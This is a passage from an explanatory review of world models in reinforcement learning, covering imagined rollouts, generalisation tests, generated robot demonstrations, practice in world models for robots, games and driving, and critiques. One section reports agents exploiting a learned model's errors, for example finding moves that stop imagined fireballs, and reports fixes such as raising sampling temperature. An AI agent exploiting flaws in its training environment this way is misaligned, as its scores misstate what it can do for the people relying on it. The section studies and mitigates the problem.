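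Not all world models fail this way. DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on imagined rollouts in a compressed version of the state, was among the most data-efficient methods on the DeepMind Control Suite when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil wrote their 2024 paper. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), later systems such as DIAMOND use diffusion models to generate imagined experience as images, but imagined rollouts are still limited by the model's accuracy and by what its data cover.

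### Agents that exploit the model's mistakes

A classifier trains on whatever errors its generator makes, but an agent trained in a world model seeks out errors that make actions look better than they are, because those errors raise its score. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and the model's estimate of each is slightly wrong in a random direction. The action with the highest estimate will almost certainly be one the model overrates, and training will steer the agent towards it.

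Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, saw this happen in a video game where the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a world model on them, and then trained an agent entirely inside the model. Some early agents found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed, but this did not work in the real game.

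To fix this, they made the world model more random. The model predicts a probability distribution over what comes next, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much its samples vary. An agent cannot rely on a trick that works only under precise conditions if the conditions keep changing. The table shows the average number of time steps that agents survived, out of a maximum of 2,100. The researchers counted the game as solved at 750.

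| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, so the agent got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge. In the real game it did slightly worse than a random agent, which survived for 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. At 1.30, the imagined game was too hard for the agent to learn much from.

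Scores in the world model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they don't show which temperature is best. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose 1.15 only by testing the agents in the real game. Scores there varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at that temperature, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

Short rollouts reduce the same problem, because they give the agent fewer steps in which to reach states where the model is wrong. Janner and colleagues found that MBPO's agents usually collected more reward in the real environment than their models predicted, which is the opposite of what model exploitation would produce.

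Collecting more real data also helps, but it corrects optimistic errors more easily than pessimistic ones. If the model overrates an action, the agent tries it, fails, and records a transition that corrects the model, but the agent has no reason to try an action that the model underrates. Sutton demonstrated this by opening a shortcut in a maze after 3,000 steps, when his agents had already learned a longer route. Only one of three versions of Dyna found the shortcut. It added a bonus to each action's value that grew with the time since the agent had last tried that action in the real maze.

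## Agents trained on generated experience in environments they have not met

Sutton's maze changed while the agents were still learning, whereas a household robot will meet most kitchens after its training has ended. The gains from world models described so far are weak evidence of how agents would perform in such new environments, because researchers mostly tested agents in the environment where the agents had collected their data, and measured how many real steps the model saved. Young and colleagues did test agents in new mazes, with mixed results.

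A new game level from the program that built the training levels is like a new photograph from the same source as the training photographs, whereas a new task, a heavier robot or an unfamiliar kitchen is closer to a distribution shift.

### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested MuZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search several moves ahead. They trained it on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly built levels, and tested it on new levels. For comparison, they built a Q-learning agent with the same network and replay strategy but no model. Scores run from 0, the minimum for each game, to 1, the maximum.

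| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to redraw the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to recognise which later screen follows from the current one | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own later internal representation | 0.64 |

MuZero beat plain Q-learning by 0.14, but little of that gain can come from imagined experience. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and moves rather than future screens, and MuZero searches through these predictions to choose its next move and to improve its training targets. The Q-learning agent that learned to make such predictions but did not search through them gained 0.09, so most of the benefit came from what the network had to learn about the games to predict them. Part of the remaining 0.05 may come from searching during the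 test, which requires no training on generated data.

The benefit of the extra prediction tasks in the last three rows also depended on the variety of training levels. With 10 levels, the tasks hardly improved the score on new levels, but with 100 or more they improved it substantially. There was a similar pattern in the experiments on pairs of digits.

New tasks were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks from Meta-World, which simulates a robot arm, and tested them on other tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

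| Training tasks | Test | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The training tasks | 85.2 | 97.6 |
| 10 | New tasks, no further training | 6.8 | 26.5 |
| 10 | New tasks, after further training on them | 80.1 | 94.1 |
| 45 | The training tasks | 55.9 | 77.2 |
| 45 | New tasks, no further training | 10.8 | 17.7 |
| 45 | New tasks, after further training on them | 78.1 | 76.7 |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks but still failed at least about three quarters of the time. Training it to redraw the screen did not clearly help on these tasks. Anand and colleagues suggest that data from the training tasks may be too narrow to train an accurate model, and that the agent still has to find out what earns a reward in the new task. For example, a model may correctly predict that pulling the handle opens a drawer without predicting that an open drawer now earns a reward.

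### A model learned from too few situations

An earlier study, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018), found that learning a model could make generalisation worse. In its simulated tasks, a random seed determines the starting situation, including the position of the goal. The study trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, agents without a model generalised well. In Thrower, where an arm throws a ball into a box, agents overfitted unless they trained on about five seeds or more.

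Zhang and colleagues then gave the networks two more outputs to predict the next state and the reward. With few training seeds, a gap between training and test scores appeared on Reacher, and the existing gap on Thrower grew. They conclude that learning a model compounds the bias in a small dataset. For example, if the box never moves during training, both the policy and the model can treat its position as fixed.

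The harm did not extend to a pole-balancing task in which the agent sees only the screen image. There, the version with extra outputs scored 25 to 35 on new seeds, compared with 16 to 23 for the plain version, though both did poorly.

These agents did not search ahead or train on imagined steps, so the study does not test generated experience directly. Its networks resemble the Q-learning agent in Anand and colleagues' experiment, which did benefit from learning a model. The results probably differ because Anand and colleagues used more varied training data, 500 levels rather than a few seeds, but the tasks and learning algorithms also differed.

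### Varying the physics inside the model

If the training data come from a single environment, a developer can add variety by altering the learned model. Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, did this for simulated robots. Their agent had only a fixed set of recorded experience from one robot and could not collect more. They trained world models on the recordings and used them to generate rollouts, and then altered each transition:

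$$s' = s + z \odot (\hat s' - s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $\hat s'$ is the recorded or predicted next state, and $z$ is a list of random factors, one for each part of the state. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. If the factor for forward speed is 1.2, the same action increases speed by 20% more than it otherwise would, as it might in a lighter robot. During training the agent receives $z$ as an extra input, so it can learn to act differently under different physics.

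At test time the agent has to estimate $z$, which it does by dividing the actual change in state by the change the world model predicts. A simple linear model learns the actual change from the steps taken so far, and it became accurate in fewer than 100 steps.

Ball and colleagues compared their method with MOPO, which also trains on imagined rollouts but avoids situations where its world models are uncertain. They varied the robot's mass and damping, using 49 combinations for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 25 for Walker2d, a walking one. With four sets of recordings for each robot, their method had the higher average reward in all eight cases, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The largest gain was on Walker2d with a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, where their method averaged 2,521 and MOPO 1,062. On HalfCheetah with mediocre recordings, the averages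 were nearly equal, at 2,967 for their method and 2,954 for MOPO.

The method also helped a four-legged robot with one crippled leg, raising its reward from 1,370 to 1,680. When HalfCheetah's limbs changed size, the agent did better assuming unchanged physics than estimating $z$, perhaps because scaling the model's predictions cannot reproduce that kind of change.

Since MOPO already trains on generated experience, these gains come from choosing what to generate. As in conventional augmentation, the developers supply an assumption that the recordings don't contain, in this case that a changed body or floor mostly makes the same movements larger or smaller. Augmenting under a different assumption, by multiplying both the current and the next state by the same factors, gave worse results than no augmentation.

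### Generated videos for a humanoid robot

Robots that learn by imitation need demonstrations, which people usually record by operating the robot remotely. This is slow, and a robot trained in one room often fails in another. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DREAMGEN*, a project led from Nvidia, generated demonstrations in four stages:

1. **Adapt a video model to the robot.** They took WAN2.1, a video generator that had learned from internet video, and trained it further on 2,884 recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down in a single lab. Their method adjusts the network with a small number of extra weights, to limit how much of the internet knowledge it loses.
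2. **Generate videos of new tasks and places.** They photographed a scene and wrote an instruction, such as watering a flower, and the model continued the photograph as a video of the robot following the instruction.
3. **Recover the actions.** A video contains no record of the commands sent to the robot's joints. An *inverse dynamics model*, trained on the same recordings, takes two frames and predicts the actions that lead from one to the other.
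4. **Train the policy.** They trained an existing robot policy, GR00T N1, on the generated frames, the instructions and the recovered actions.

For the tests of new behaviours and new places, the policy was trained only on generated videos. The baseline was the same policy trained on the real pick-and-place recordings. The table shows average success rates in percent, from ten attempts per task.

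| Test | Tasks | Real recordings only | Generated videos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviours in the lab | 14 | 11.2 | 43.2 |
| Familiar and new behaviours in ten new places | 13 | 0.0 | 28.5 |

Jang and colleagues count 22 new behaviours, but their results list 14 in the lab and 7 in the new places, with watering flowers in both. The scores include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in a pouring task, which explains how a policy trained only on pick-and-place scored 40% on pouring. With generated videos, the robot scored 95% on watering flowers and 90% on hitting a keyboard, but 10% on closing a lunchbox. Ten attempts are too few to measure a single task precisely, though the averages differ by far more than chance would explain.

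This is supervised learning, with the frames and the instruction as inputs and the actions as labels, so the experiment belongs with the classifier experiments. The inverse dynamics model plays the same role as a teacher model that labels unlabelled samples. Its labels may fit the video and still be wrong for the instruction. If the generated video shows the robot knocking over a cup it should have lifted, the policy learns to knock over the cup when told to lift it.

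The generator also learned from outside data. The robot's recordings contain no pouring or ironing, but WAN2.1 had been trained on internet video, where such actions are common. Jang and colleagues did not compare their method with ones that learn from human video, so it is still unclear whether real footage of people doing these tasks would help as much. Retrieval raised the same question for images. The developers also knew the new places, since they took the first frames there and wrote prompts for the tested tasks. This is like preparing a classifier for sketches by requesting sketches from a generator. The result shows that a photograph and a sentence can partly replace demonstrations in a new room, but not that the robot could cope with a room nobody had photographed.

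In other experiments, generated videos supplemented real demonstrations of the tested tasks. On four tasks for the humanoid, including hammering and folding, the success rate was 37% with 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task and 46% when the policy also trained on 300 generated ones. It was 69% with all 100 real demonstrations per task and no generated ones. In a simulated kitchen, a policy trained only on 240,000 generated demonstrations succeeded 20.6% of the time, compared with 17.4% for 720 human demonstrations and 32.1% for 2,400. Generating the 240,000 demonstrations took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors.

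### Robot policies that practise inside a world model

DreamGen's video model cannot show what would happen if the robot acted differently. Other groups use models that take the robot's actions as input, so that a policy can be trained in them. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on about 95,600 recorded robot episodes from 564 scenes. About 19,000 of the episodes were failures, so the model could also learn what happens when a grasp misses.

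Guo and colleagues then ran an existing policy inside the model on unfamiliar objects and instructions. The policy tended to repeat the same behaviour, so they reworded the instructions or changed the starting position to get more varied rollouts. They had people pick out the successful rollouts and trained the policy on those. Its success rate on new instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. The imagined rollouts probably taught the policy which of its skills to use, and Guo and colleagues do not expect similar gains in basic motor skill on instructions it already knows.

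The strongest 2026 evidence for training by trial and error in a world model comes from Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*. They started with a policy trained to imitate real demonstrations and let it practise in a video world model, where the vision-language model GPT-4o judged whether each imagined attempt had succeeded. They then tested the policy on real robots, on four tasks it had not practised, with ten attempts per task repeated five times. They also tried imitating successful imagined rollouts, as Guo and colleagues did, and practising in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator. The table shows success rates in percent.

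| Task | Real demonstrations only | Imitating imagined successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

Practice in the world model gave the best result on three of the four tasks, even though only SIMPLER's practice included simulated copies of the test scenes, which gave it an advantage. The eggplant results are too large to attribute to chance. However, the tasks were new only to the practice stage. The policy and the world model had both trained on large collections of real robot recordings, and the tests used the same type of robot.

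Imitating imagined successes helped little here, although it more than doubled the success rate in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to the imagined rollouts, and that GPT-4o may have labelled failures as successes. Guo and colleagues used human judges, which may explain part of the difference.

Sharma and colleagues also let the policy practise from a single image of the test scene. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on the other tasks generally fell. Practice did not work when the image was very different from the world model's training data.

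Several other 2026 studies with real robots measure improvement on familiar tasks. In *WoVR+* (2026), practice in a shared world model raised average success on six tasks from 39.2% to 55.8%, after 100 demonstrations and 120 recorded attempts for each task. These studies also support the earlier finding that better generators give larger gains. In *GroundedDream* (2026), practice in a world model raised success on four tasks by 20 percentage points over imitation alone, and by 12 points over practice in the same model before its developers corrected its physics. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares Ctrl-World with a model that follows the robot's actions more closely. Policies improved with the second model had success rates 12 to 24 points higher on four tasks, with 25 attempts each.

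*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) tests a robot on nuts of two sizes that it had not trained on. The new method aligned a wrench with one size in 12 of 15 attempts and with the other in 5 of 15, compared with 11 and 3 for an older method. The differences are only one and two attempts, and because both methods used learned world models, the test cannot measure what such a model adds.

Policies still need real tests because they can do better inside a world model than on a real robot, as they did in the models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026). Sharma and colleagues report that extra instructions and distracting objects during practice raised success from 74% to about 80%, but they measured this in the world model, so it is weaker evidence than their results on real robots.

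### Games and driving

In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), game agents learned to generate predictions of the screens that would follow their actions. After training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, the agent solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes, compared with 2% for an agent trained only to choose actions. Replacing the predicted screens with blank or outdated ones sharply reduced success, so the agent was using them. Both agents had to make five moves before they received the next real screen, which favours an agent that can predict screens. The agent also generates screens while it plays, so the result supports using a model to plan as much as using it to generate training data.

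*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines how much agents depend on fresh real experience by freezing the finished world models of several agents and training a new policy entirely inside each one. On 26 Atari games, the new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, in 22 for each of two other agents, and in all 26 for a fourth. Each agent had only one training run, but the pattern is consistent. The original policies trained while real play kept correcting the model. An agent that enters a new environment after training has no such correction, so a good score in a familiar game does not show that its world model is good enough to learn from alone.

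Driving companies offer less evidence about unfamiliar conditions. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports only qualitative improvements, noticed by the developers' road testers, for its policy trained in a world model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a report by the carmaker, describes a policy that trained in generated scenes and then adjusted its speed earlier than a leading competitor, for example when other cars merged. The test scenes came from data held out of training, but they were simulations, so they do not show how the policy would drive on real roads.

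*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports a simulated test in which a driving policy had collisions in 4.2% of cases, compared with 6.9% for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, on scenes the policy had not trained on. Most of the difference came from rear collisions (3.0% compared with 5.3%), while the rates of frontal collisions were similar (0.9% and 1.0%). However, the developers turned the world model's own network into the policy rather than training a policy on generated samples, much as Li and colleagues used a diffusion model directly as a classifier.

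*Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a policy trained on 100,000 imagined three-second episodes and then refined in CARLA, the simulator also used for its 220 test routes. A good score on those routes would therefore not show how much the imagined episodes contributed.

### Objections to current world models

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a world model should simulate every possibility an agent could act on, and that most systems described as world models do not. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora produce one fixed course of events and cannot show the result of a different action. Game models such as Genie 2 stay coherent for only a minute or two, and models for driving or robotics are limited to their own domains.

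The objection about actions applies to DreamGen's video model, but recovering the actions afterwards is workable for imitation, which needs only examples of success. Learning by trial and error also requires seeing the consequences of mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues used a model that responds to each action.

Xing and colleagues also reply to a school of thought associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Its proponents argue that sensory data are better than text because they are far more plentiful, and that a model should represent the world in continuous numbers instead of discrete tokens. They also argue that models that generate one step after another will eventually go wrong, that reconstructing raw data wastes effort on irrelevant detail, and that agents should plan with a world model because reinforcement learning needs too many trials.

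On data, Xing and colleagues answer that video is highly redundant, while text records things no camera can capture, such as motives and past engineering failures. On tokens, they prove that for bounded inputs and any chosen precision, a finite vocabulary and a finite sentence length are enough to give different descriptions to any two inputs that differ by more than that precision. The theorem shows that such a code exists, but not that training would find it or that a model could use it to predict the future well.

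The evidence on reconstruction is mixed. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, reconstructing the screen improved scores on new levels, but predicting internal representations improved them more, which supports LeCun's side. Reconstruction can also neglect the most important part of the screen. The Pong study suggests that the world models had not learned the ball, which covers very few pixels, well enough. Anand and colleagues had anticipated this problem and added a penalty for the worst-reconstructed pixel.

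Xing and colleagues propose using the model to train agents by reinforcement learning on simulated experience, where trials take computing time but avoid real-world risk. Sharma and colleagues' robots are the best support for this so far. The Atari results suggest the main difficulty is that simulation solves the problem of needing many trials only if the model is accurate in the situations the agent will face.
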